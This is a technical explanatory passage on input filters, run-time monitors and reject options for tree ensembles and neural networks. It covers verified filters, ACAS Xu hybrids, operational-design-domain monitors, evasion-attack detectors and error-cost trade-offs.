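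*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) goes further by rounding every input to a point on a fixed grid before the network receives it. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so a program can run the network on all of them and check each answer. A tree ensemble's thresholds already form a grid. We could replace x1 with a label for "below 4", "4 to 7" or "at least 7", and give that label to both the filter and the trees. Both would then always place an input on the same side of each threshold.

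Missing values are easy to overlook when writing a filter. Delseny and colleagues list decision trees as unable to handle them, but XGBoost still returns an answer by sending a missing value down a default branch chosen during training. Suppose x1 is 5, x2 is missing, and the default branches are the ones for high values of x2. The model returns −1. In most programming languages, however, any comparison with a missing number is false, so a filter that refuses inputs "if x1 is from 4 to 7 and x2 is at least 6" lets this one through. A safer filter lists what it accepts: "accept if x1 is below 4, or x1 is at least 7, or x2 is below 6". All three comparisons are false for this input, so the filter refuses it.

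Categories cause a similar problem. A dataset might store a house's heating as three yes-or-no columns for gas, oil and electricity. A house with a type of heating that wasn't in the training data gets three noes. If the solver's proof assumes that exactly one column is "yes", it doesn't cover this house. The method by Sato and colleagues handles only numeric inputs, so users have to extend it before applying it to a model with categories.

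The boxes also apply only to the trees they were computed from. If retraining moved tree 2's threshold from 7 to 7.5, the violating region would grow from an area of 12 to 14, and the old filter would miss a seventh of it. Sato and colleagues warn that retraining can affect the whole model and introduce new faults in ways developers can't easily control. So the engineer has to recompute the boxes for every new version. It would also be sensible to store a fingerprint of the model file with the boxes, so that the filter won't start if someone has replaced the model.

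The filter controls only what reaches the model, so the whole system meets the property only if the fallback for rejected inputs does too. For the two-tree model, a fallback that always answers 1 would satisfy the property, although 1 might be a poor answer. Rejecting an input is harmless when a bank can ask a loan officer to look at the application tomorrow, but dangerous when an aircraft on a collision course needs advice within a second.

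### Errors in the measurements

A measurement error can't let a violation through if the property concerns the numbers the model receives and the filter checks those same numbers, because the proof holds whether or not they are accurate.

The error does matter if the limit concerns the real conditions, as operating limits usually do. Suppose nobody may use the two-tree model when the true x1 is from 4 to 7 and the true x2 is at least 6, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5. A true x1 of 4 may then appear as 3.5, and a value just under 7 may appear as almost 7.5. To be safe, the filter has to refuse readings with x1 from 3.5 to 7.5 and x2 from 5.5 to 10. This raises the blocked area from 12% to 18%. (Readings of x2 above 10 are outside the domain, so the filter refuses them anyway.)

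The same wider box is needed if the filter's reading can differ from the model's by up to 0.5, for instance because they are taken at slightly different moments. If the filter and the model use separate sensors and each can be off by 0.5, the readings can differ by 1. The box then has to run from 3 to 8 in x1 and from 5 to 10 in x2, which covers 25% of the area.

Adding a margin around a rejected region increases its volume by a larger percentage as the number of inputs grows. If a box covers 30% of the range of each of seven inputs, widening it by 1% of the range on every side increases its volume by 57%. For a region that the filter accepts, the margin shrinks the region instead. If a component may operate between 20 and 50 metres and the altimeter can be off by 2 metres, the filter should accept only readings from 22 to 48 metres.

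All of this assumes that someone knows the largest possible error. For many sensors, only the typical error is known. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, a margin of 0.5 is too small for about one in 44 readings taken right at the edge of a box. No reasonable margin helps when a sensor gets stuck or a clerk leaves out a digit.

### Refusing everything the property applies to

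Many properties have the form "if the input meets condition A, the output must meet condition B". In the first house-price property, A is a living room of at least 7,000 square feet and B is a price of at least 500,000. A filter can guarantee any property like this by refusing every input that meets A, because no accepted input can then violate the property, whatever the model outputs. This requires no search and no access to the trees, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. The argument is simple logic rather than a published finding, but it changes the purpose of searching for failing regions.

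For the two-tree model, refusing all of A means refusing everything with x1 at 4 or above, which is 60% of the area. A solver search reduces this to 12%. For the house-price model, refusing all of A means refusing half of the domain by volume, compared with about 18% for the five boxes that Sato and colleagues found in 18 minutes. In both cases, the search reduces the number of harmless inputs the filter refuses but does not strengthen the guarantee. If the sales records show that hardly any houses have such large living rooms, an engineer could reasonably skip the search.

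This also suggests running the search in the opposite direction. Sato and colleagues start with nothing blocked and add boxes, so some violations can get through if they stop early. An engineer could instead start by refusing all of A, then release any part that the solver proves free of violations. For the two-tree model, one query shows that inputs with x2 below 6 are safe, which reduces the refused area from 60% to 24%. Another shows that inputs with x1 at 7 or above are safe, which reduces it to 12%. The filter guarantees the property after every step, so the engineer can stop at any point. The proof by Kuruma and colleagues about large houses with high construction grades would justify one such release.

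This approach is useless for properties without a condition. "Every price must be above 50,000" applies to all houses, so the filter would refuse every input.

### Input filter or output check?

Sato and colleagues argue that an input filter is more efficient than an output check because it catches failures before the model runs. They consider it better for systems that need to handle failures quickly. They didn't time the two against each other, and the comparison here is also inferred from the size of their model, not taken from a published finding.

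The filter for the first property has five boxes over seven input variables. Checking one input takes at most 70 comparisons, two per variable for each box. The model has 100 trees up to three tests deep, so running it takes about 300 comparisons. Checking the output takes two more, one for the living room and one for the price.

| | Input filter | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for a refused input | 70 | 302 |
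| Comparisons for an accepted input | 370 | 302 |
| Preparation | 822 solver calls | none |
| What it refuses | all violations and some harmless inputs | only violations |

On these figures, the filter saves work only if it refuses more than about 23% of all inputs. A better-written filter would check the size of the living room first, because all five boxes start at 6,977 square feet or more. Most houses would then need only one comparison, but the output check can also stop after one comparison for those houses, since the property doesn't apply to them. A modern processor makes a few hundred comparisons in about a microsecond, so the difference in speed between the two methods is negligible. Avoiding a run of a large neural network could save much more time.

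The output check has more important advantages. It compares the model's actual output with the property, so it refuses an input only if the model violates the property there. For the stricter property from the section on growing boxes, it would refuse 52% of the area, while the boxes refuse 58% even after cutting. It also keeps working after retraining, and the model's rounding can't cause a mismatch because the check tests whatever the model returned.

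An output check can repair an answer instead of refusing it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a method that corrects a network's output at run time so that it meets stated safety constraints, and reports that this guarantees safety for all 45 corrected collision-avoidance networks. For the house-price model, the equivalent would be to take any house with a huge living room and a predicted price below 500,000, and raise the price to 500,000. The new price meets the property, though the house might not be worth that much.

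An output check is usually the better way to enforce a property that concerns a single input and its output, but an input filter is better in several situations.

One case is when the property compares two inputs. To check whether a loan decision depends on race, an output check has to run the model again for every other race, which is only four extra runs if there are five races. But if the protected attribute is age and the other variables may also differ slightly, there are far too many alternatives to try for each applicant. An input filter only has to check whether the applicant is in a region that a tool such as BoxQTE has already found. In the three-tree loan model, the unfair region contains everyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600, so the filter wouldn't need the applicant's race.

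In other cases, the model must not run on certain inputs. The model might belong to a supplier that isn't allowed to receive some customers' data, or that charges for every call. A small drone may not have enough power to run all of its models at once. An output check doesn't help in these cases because the model has to run before its output can be checked.

Sometimes people also need to know in advance which cases the system will refuse. A bank may want to tell customers which applications go to a loan officer and hire enough officers to handle them. A pilot can plan a route that stays within a written altitude limit, whereas an output check detects a problem only once the aircraft has reached the altitude where it occurs.

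In the remaining case, the failure doesn't show in the output. An estimate of 600,000 for a house worth 900,000 looks normal. If a slice search has shown that the model is often wrong about some group of houses, only an input filter can use that finding. The helicopter weight estimator similarly needs a validity flag based on its inputs, because its last step forces every estimate into a plausible range.

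### The ACAS Xu hybrid

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) described a hybrid design that combines a learned model with an input filter and an unusually good fallback. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Once a second, it looks up in a set of tables whether the aircraft should carry on or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 GB, which is a lot for aircraft computers. Other researchers had replaced them with much smaller neural networks, but the networks' output sometimes differs from the tables.

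1. Train neural networks to reproduce the advice in the tables.
2. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges are the values listed in the tables.
3. For each box, try to prove that the network can only give advice that the table gives at one of the box's corners. A fast tool called DeepPoly, which returns either "yes" or "unknown", goes first. Two slower solvers then handle the unknown boxes.
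4. Store every box that fails, along with its part of the table.
5. In flight, check whether the current input is in a stored box. If it is, use the table. Otherwise, use the network.

The fallback is safe by definition because the tables are the approved specification of what the system should do. Sending an input to the fallback therefore uses some memory but doesn't make the advice worse.

The proof guarantees that the network matches the table exactly in only 87% of the boxes, those where the table gives the same advice at every corner. In the others, the table's advice changes somewhere inside the box, and the network passes even if it changes its advice in a different place.

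A more serious limitation is that Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft, at 438 and 414 feet per second. They justify this by saying that these speeds are the worst case most of the time and that the decisions are similar for slower aircraft, but neither reason is a proof. An aircraft flying at another speed is outside the verified domain, so a strict filter would have to send its inputs to the full table. With the speeds fixed, there were 304,000 boxes, which the slower solvers took 48 to 63 hours to process, depending on the network. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, exactly 121 times as many. (The paper prints this number as 36,784.10⁶, with a decimal comma.) At the same rate, that would take eight to ten months, which seems reasonable for a system that may fly for decades.

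Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that their best networks agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. These averages can hide poor performance when a manoeuvre is needed, because the right advice is usually to carry on. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) finds that neural networks for ACAS Xu match the tables in only about 57% to 70% of the states that call for an avoidance manoeuvre, depending on the network. Without the stored boxes, such networks would be least reliable when the aircraft needs to avoid a collision.

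Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, one for turning (HCAS) and one for climbing and descending (VCAS). They ran the networks on every point of the tables' grid, rather than using a solver, and stored each point where the advice was wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS.

In use, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point before checking it against the stored points, so the check and the network always receive the same value. But the guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues' proofs cover everything inside a box. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring grid points, so the hybrid may give different advice from the original when an input lies between them. Christensen and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to those inputs.

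Speed isn't a problem, since the hybrids took 20 and 46 microseconds per input on an ordinary processor and the system has a full second. The memory savings are less convincing. The hybrids need 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for a version of ACAS X that uses only tables. But the hybrids cover simplified systems with only about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. Since the system rounds its inputs and needs only the advice, a plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the hybrid in both cases, and would have no errors to correct. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS hybrid to 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain list. Still, the argument for the hybrid depends on the full-size systems, which they say are up to four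 orders of magnitude larger and which they haven't tested.

### Monitors generated from operating limits

The ACAS Xu filter enforces limits that came from analysing the model. Engineers can also build a filter directly from an operational design domain, without analysing the model. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) generates such checks automatically. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A script then turns each limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. When a rule's condition becomes true, the monitor reports a violation.

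They tried this on a drone with a learned component that detects people on a landing pad. The component's limits are an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll angles of at most 10 degrees either way. These limits match the conditions in which the team recorded the training data. People would look too small in images taken above 50 metres and too big in images taken below 20 metres.

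The altitude also has warning limits at 25 and 45 metres, which give advance warning that an output check couldn't. A drone descending at 2 metres per second would have 2.5 seconds between the warning and the actual limit, in which the system could hand over to a fallback.

The hardest part was connecting the limits to the drone's data. The limits give altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's software records it in millimetres above sea level. Someone had to match the names by hand, convert the units and add the height of the test site. In the resulting rules, the limits of 20 and 50 metres became 200 and 230, which implies a site 180 metres above sea level. At a site 200 metres above sea level, the same rules would allow the drone to operate from 0 to 30 metres above the ground instead of 20 to 50, even though they translated the written limits correctly for the original site.

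Some limits are difficult to check because no sensor measures them directly. Torens and colleagues discuss defining such conditions through measurements, for example by counting rain as light if the drop size and rainfall rate are low enough. Concepts such as "urban environment" are harder to define this way. If a necessary sensor is missing or fails, nobody can tell whether the component is within its limits, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the component can't be used safely. The filter should therefore reject an input whenever it can't determine whether the limits are met.

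The monitor found an altitude violation in the recorded drone flights. In a second test, the team changed a simulated airliner's autopilot settings to force it outside its limits. Both tests used recorded data, so they show that the method of translating limits into rules works, but not how a monitor would perform in flight. They also don't show whether the component detects people reliably within its limits.

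### Choosing between components with different limits

In later work, the monitor selects which components to use instead of only reporting violations. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Schirmer and Durak) considers an aircraft with several sensors or models that do the same job under different conditions. Before each step, the system computes every state the aircraft could be in next. It then switches on enough components that at least one will be within its limits in each of those states.

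In their example, a laser altimeter works from 0 to 30 metres and a satellite-based one works from 15 to 1,000 metres. The aircraft can move up or down by at most 5 metres per step. At 10 metres, it could next be at 5, 10 or 15 metres, so the laser altimeter alone is enough. At 30 metres, it could next be at 25, 30 or 35 metres. The laser altimeter would be out of range at 35 metres, so the system switches to the satellite-based one, which covers all three.

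They apply the same idea to models that detect people on the ground. One covers altitudes from 0 to 20 metres, another 20 to 50 metres, and a third 40 to 60 metres. A developer can train and certify each model for its own limits and add a new one without changing the others. The selection mechanism is a small, ordinary program, and the developer can compute most of its decisions in advance and store them in a table.

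However, the example limits don't quite achieve what Torens and colleagues want. They introduce the mechanism partly because a small drone usually can't run all of its models at once. The two lower models share only a single altitude, 20 metres. With steps of 5 metres, a drone at that altitude could next be at 15 or 25 metres, and neither model covers both, so the drone would have to run the two together. Extending one of them by 5 metres would solve this for altitude. The speed limits also leave a gap. The lowest model works only up to 5 metres per second and the middle one up to 15, so a drone that descends below 20 metres at 10 metres per second has no valid model.

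The system is guaranteed only to use a component that is within its limits if one exists. When none exists, Torens and colleagues leave the situation to the aircraft's emergency procedures. The guarantee also depends on the list of possible next states being complete, so a gust that moves the drone 8 metres in one step could leave it with the wrong component switched on. They also assume that components start instantly, which real sensors and models may not do. A flight test is still to come.

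## Can a run-time check catch failures that no written limit describes?

A monitor here means any check that runs alongside the model while it is in use. The drone monitor in the previous section raises an alarm when the drone flies too high, but it has no rule for when the model misses a person from 30 metres, which is a permitted height. To catch failures like this, engineers build monitors that learn from data what the model's inputs or behaviour normally look like.

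### Three questions about an input

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check.

- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the input is within the stated limits.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong on this input, using its output or its internal values.

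A model can fail on inputs that its written limits allow. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) that predicts flight delays. Its training data happened to contain only daytime flights. The model worked very well for most daytime flights, including ones much longer than those in the training data, but its average error was more than four times as large on overnight flights. A written limit that allowed any flight of up to ten hours would still let through overnight flights within that length.

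| Flight | Within the limits? | Like the training data? | Model likely to be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, daytime | yes | yes | yes |
| Eight hours, daytime | yes | no | yes |
| Eight hours, overnight | yes | no | no |
| Two hours, daytime, during a strike | yes | yes | no |

An out-of-distribution monitor would needlessly reject the eight-hour daytime flight. It would also accept the flight during the strike, because the model has no input for strikes and the flight's input values look ordinary.

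The last column also depends on the model. A tree ensemble treats all durations above its highest threshold alike, so it might be badly wrong about the eight-hour daytime flight even though the linear model was right. The flight would be equally unfamiliar in both cases.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. They warn that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples that the model gets wrong, and an out-of-distribution monitor has no basis for rejecting these familiar inputs.

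They are right about how to judge a monitor, but judging one that way requires labels, which are scarcest for unfamiliar inputs. As with limits learned from data, that lack of evidence can be a reason to refuse such inputs.

Researchers don't all use "model scope" in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as out of scope if it does not activate the meaningful internal features that the network's answer normally relies on. Under that definition, the network's answer to an out-of-scope input can still happen to be correct.

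### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their figures don't carry over to tree ensembles because the inputs are images, but they measured all three kinds on the same scale.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the image, including its brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the network's internal values instead of its inputs. Each box encloses a group of values that accompanied correct detections in training, and the monitor checks whether new values fall outside the boxes.

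The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen in training. The network failed on 20.2% of the images, either missing the runway or marking the wrong place. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Failures refused | Correct answers refused | Failure rate among accepted images |
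|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column shows that the three monitors together reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have removed 41% of the failures, and the monitors removed 48%. Dario and colleagues emphasise this 48%, and that the monitors' separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain. They take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the gains of unrelated monitors would nearly add up too, even if each rejected images at random.

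Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected were failures. The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, because an aircraft shouldn't rely on the network outside the network's limits even when its output is correct.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with noise, blur, fog and extra brightness. With the mildest noise, the network still got 68% of the images right, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of all the images. With a medium amount of "frosted" blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, but the same monitor rejected only 19%, about the same share as with clean images, and missed 85% of the failures. The monitor reacts to changes in the four properties it measures, whether or not those changes make the network less accurate, which is the problem that Guérin and colleagues describe.

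The out-of-model-scope monitor also did badly on degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught about one in 17 of those failures. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

### Relations that hold throughout the training data

Fariha and colleagues propose conformance constraints for tables of numbers. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of the variables that hardly varies across the training data. In the flight data, one such sum is arrival time minus departure time minus duration, all in minutes.

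| Departure | Arrival | Duration | Arrival − departure − duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |

The last column has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6. Fariha and colleagues set the limits four standard deviations either side of the average, so here they are about −15 and 14. An overnight flight that leaves at 22:30, arrives at 06:10 and takes 458 minutes gives −1,438. The data don't include the arrival date, so the subtraction is wrong by a whole day.

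An eight-hour flight from 08:00 to 16:00 gives 0 and meets the constraint. Limits set the same way on duration alone would end at about six hours and exclude this flight.

An input within the limits scores 0. An input outside them scores 1 − e^(−d/s), where d is the distance past the limit and s is the standard deviation. A flight five minutes past the limit scores about 0.75, and the overnight flight scores almost exactly 1.

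The method finds the relations in the training data, so nobody has to think of them in advance. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that turns the columns of a table into uncorrelated weighted sums. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to the sums that vary least, although analysts usually keep those that vary most. They do this because a model can come to depend on a relation that always held in training. For a category such as the month, the method can learn separate limits for each value, and it gives the maximum score to any value that was absent from the training data.

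However, the less useful sums still affect the score. Under the paper's formula, a sum with a standard deviation of 2 gets only about three times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 50. A very long daytime flight could therefore get a noticeable score. Someone also still has to choose the score at which the filter rejects an input.

The limits extend beyond the data by design. Given the records (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), the method accepts (5, 50), which continues the trend, whereas a convex hull would exclude it. Such limits could also catch some of the impossible houses from earlier sections, if the difference between living-room size and total house size varies little among recorded houses.

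Conformance constraints don't require access to the model, which is convenient but limits what they can detect. Fariha and colleagues report that the constraints reliably predict when to distrust linear models, which combine all their inputs in one sum. But a tree ensemble that never tests the arrival time gives the same answer whatever the arrival time is, so a strange value does no harm. The constraints are still an out-of-distribution monitor, though one with a better definition of what counts as unfamiliar.

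### Comparing the leaves that an input reaches

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the OC-score (short for "output configuration"), which compares inputs by the tree leaves they reach.

1. Run the training examples through the ensemble and record which leaf each one reaches in every tree. Keep only the examples that the model classifies correctly.
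2. Do the same for the new input and note the class that the model predicts.
3. Compare its leaves with those of every recorded example of that class, and count the trees in which they differ.
4. The smallest count is the score. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model gives no answer.

The input x1 = 5 and x2 = 8 reaches the −1 leaf in tree 1 of the two-tree model and the 0 leaf in tree 2. In the first section, we supposed that no training example reached both. An example with x1 = 8 and x2 = 8 shares the first leaf but not the second, so the score is 1 out of 2. (The two-tree model predicts a number instead of a class, so we compare the input with all the examples.)

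A score above 0 isn't suspicious in itself, because most boxes contain no training data and many ordinary inputs must land in one of these empty boxes. Devos and colleagues counted 385,214 boxes in an ensemble of only 8 trees, for a dataset of about 20,600 records. The score is the number of trees in which an input's box differs from the nearest occupied one.

Devos and colleagues designed the score to detect evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. They trained three kinds of ensemble on eight datasets, generated attacks with four methods, and mixed the attacks with an equal number of normal inputs. The table shows averages for XGBoost models. Each figure is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a high-confidence attack, the model typically assigns a high probability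 to its wrong answer.

| Method | What it measures | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | Differences in leaves | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ambiguity | How unsure the model is | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around the input | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the input | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The last two methods are ordinary anomaly detectors that use only the inputs. They perform poorly because the attacks change the inputs so little. But these changes move an input to different leaves in many trees, which the OC-score detects. The OC-score was also fast, taking less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets.

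These results are impressive, but they concern deliberate attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the score also predicts ordinary mistakes. The score probably misses mistakes in well-populated regions, such as the married people in the census data, because the leaves there should look normal.

Devos and colleagues also prove that attacks score higher on average, assuming that no two tests in the ensemble are identical and that attacks land in boxes that rarely contain data and whose neighbours, in terms of leaves, rarely contain data either. The second assumption is very close to the conclusion, so the proof mostly makes the intuition precise.

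The threshold is also hard to choose, as Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) admit in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work. They say that the acceptable detection rate depends on the application. If attacks are rare, most refusals will be false alarms, as with the failure rules that Jodat and colleagues learned.

### A second test of the OC-score

*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) tested the OC-score on four datasets of network and vehicle traffic. The score's accuracy was 97% and 98% on two of them but only 50% and 56% on the other two, where it ranked attacks no better than guessing, even though the threshold was tuned for each dataset. The paper doesn't explain the failures, but the attacks in those two datasets may have changed too few leaves to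 stand out.

Their own tool, Iceman, reached at least 98% on all four. It uses VoTE, a verification tool covered in the section on solvers, to find regions near known records where a small change flips the model's answer. It then flags new inputs that seem to lie in or near those regions. For speed, Iceman stores the regions as one list of intervals per variable and adds up the weights of the variables whose values fall in a stored interval. The lists don't record which intervals belonged together, so an input can match on every variable without being in any of the regions.

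The comparison probably favors Iceman, because Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani generated the test attacks with VoTE and Veritas, and VoTE also built Iceman's regions. Still, the OC-score's two failures show that its results on one group of datasets don't guarantee similar results on another. There don't seem to be any 2025 or 2026 tests on tabular data that settle how often the OC-score fails.

### Why it is so hard to catch every attack

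None of the attacks in these experiments tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the OC-score could evade it with the mixed-integer encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues, which has a variable for every leaf. The attacker would pick a training example from the wrong class and require the changed input to share, for instance, at least 90 of that example's 100 leaves. Any solution would fool the model and get a low OC-score. An engineer could run the same search to test the detector before using it.

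Run-time checks also face a more general obstacle. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), by Florian Tramèr, shows that a detector that works against every attack up to a given size could be turned into a classifier that resists attacks up to about half that size.

Suppose a model with a detector accepts every original input and classifies it correctly. Suppose also that if an attacker changes an input by up to 2 units, the model either still gives the right class or rejects the changed input. We can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and resists changes of up to 1 unit. When it receives an input, it searches everything within 1 unit for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the model's class for that input. The search always succeeds because the original input is within 1 unit. Any accepted input it finds is at most 2 units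 from the original, so its class must be right.

Researchers have found it very difficult to build classifiers that resist attacks. If a detector could stop all attacks, such a classifier would also exist, so we should be sceptical of claims to have built such a detector.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The detector has to stop every possible change up to the given size, not only those that known attack methods produce.
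- It has to accept the original inputs. Any that it refuses count as errors, and the new classifier may get them wrong.
- The measure of size has to obey the triangle inequality, so that two changes of 1 unit never add up to more than 2.
- The new classifier may take as long as it needs for its search, which could be far too long to be practical.

Detectors can still be useful despite this result. A detector can catch most attacks from known methods, as the OC-score did on many datasets, or run much faster than the equivalent classifier. It can also stop more attacks if it refuses many ordinary inputs. The argument doesn't rule out perfect detection either. If a solver can prove that a small tree ensemble resists all changes of a certain size around an input, there is no successful attack of that size to detect. The result also doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker.

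### Training a monitor on its own mistakes

A monitor can also learn from examples of failures. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, train monitors for autonomous systems without looking inside the systems' learned components. Each monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which the model is safe to use. An early warning gives a fallback time to take over. They tested the approach in an autonomous driving case study.

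They improve the monitor by counterexample-guided refinement. In general, this kind of training has four steps.

1. Run the system many times, and record the observations and whether each run stayed safe.
2. Train a monitor to predict the outcome from the observations.
3. Search for runs on which the monitor is wrong, add them to the data and train it again.
4. When the search stops finding mistakes, check on new runs how often the monitor is right.

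Torfah and Seshia also use conformance testing, which checks whether a monitor agrees with the system's actual behaviour. (It has nothing to do with conformance constraints.)

The third step helps because random runs may contain very few failures, while the search concentrates on cases that are hard for the monitor. But the monitor can learn only about conditions that the search varies. If the simulated runs include fog and darkness but never a dirty camera, the monitor may well miss failures that a dirty camera causes on the road.

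If a tree ensemble is meant to satisfy a stated property and the monitor is a small decision tree, a solver could search for an input that the monitor accepts and on which the ensemble violates the property. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, the learned monitor has the same guarantee as the filters in the previous section. The guarantee covers only violations of the stated property, not wrong answers in general.

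### What a measured error rate covers

Without such a proof, an engineer can at best measure how often the model is wrong on the inputs that the monitor accepts. Suppose we collect 1,000 labelled inputs from actual use, none of which were used to train the monitor or choose its threshold. If the monitor accepts 900 and the model is wrong on 18 of those, the error rate among accepted inputs is about 2%, and probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. We should also check the 100 refused inputs. If the model is wrong on only two or three of them, the monitor is doing little better than refusing inputs at random.

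This estimate applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample. In the runway experiment, the out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors together accepted 73% of the clean images, and the network was wrong on 18% of those. With the medium frosted blur, they accepted 67%, and the network was wrong on 41% of those. The refusal rate rose only from 27% to 33%, so on its own it gave little sign that the error rate on accepted images had more than doubled.

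## When is it better to change the model than to filter its inputs?

A filter reduces the number of cases the model handles, but the refused cases still need answers. What matters to users is the error rate of the whole system:

system error = share accepted × model's error rate on accepted inputs + share refused × fallback's error rate on refused inputs

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 records, and a slice search finds 500 records on which it is wrong 30% of the time. The model makes 1,000 errors, 150 of them in the slice. A filter that refuses the slice leaves 850 errors among 9,500 accepted records, a rate of 8.9%. If the fallback is wrong on 15% of the refused records, it adds 75 errors, and the system's error rate is 9.25%.

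A fallback that is wrong more than 30% of the time makes the filter harmful, even though the error rate on accepted records is 8.9%. The engineer has to measure the fallback's error rate on the refused records, because cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for a loan officer. The engineer should also measure the model's error rate on the slice again, using held-out data. If the true rate is only 20%, a fallback that is wrong 25% of the time adds errors.

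Retraining could achieve the same result without refusing anyone. A new model that is wrong on 15% of the slice, and no worse elsewhere, would also have an error rate of 9.25%.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Refusals can also cost money. Suppose an error costs 200 dollars and a loan officer charges 20 dollars per case. Refusing the 500 cases in the slice then costs 10,000 dollars and prevents 75 errors that would have cost 15,000. At 40 dollars per case, the filter would cost 5,000 dollars more than it saves.

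*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the study of such trade-offs to Chow's 1970 work on the reject option. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the expected cost of using the model's answer equals the chance that it is wrong. Chow's rule is therefore to refuse whenever that chance is greater than c. In the example, c is 0.25, which is 0.15 for the fallback's errors plus 20/200 for the officer's time. The slice's error rate is 0.30, so filtering is cheaper than using the model's answers. If the officer's time cost 40 dollars per case, c would be 0.35 and filtering would be more expensive.

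The rule applies to individual inputs, while a slice filter uses the average error rate across the slice. If the model is wrong on 5% of one half of the slice and 55% of the other, the filter needlessly refuses the 250 records in the first half. A narrower slice might fix this, but there would be fewer records to confirm it.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, as the filter gets stricter. The table shows four points on such a curve and the system's error rate at each. The slices don't overlap, and the fallback is wrong on 15% of the inputs in each.

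| Refused | Coverage | Error rate on accepted records | System error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 500 records with 30% errors | 95% | 8.9% | 9.25% |
| Also 2,000 records with 20% errors | 75% | 6.0% | 8.25% |
| Also 1,000 records with 10% errors | 65% | 5.4% | 8.75% |

The last step raises accuracy on the accepted records but lowers the system's overall accuracy, because the fallback is less accurate than the model on those 1,000 records. An engineer who looks only at the risk-coverage curve would miss this.

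### Refusals can fall unequally

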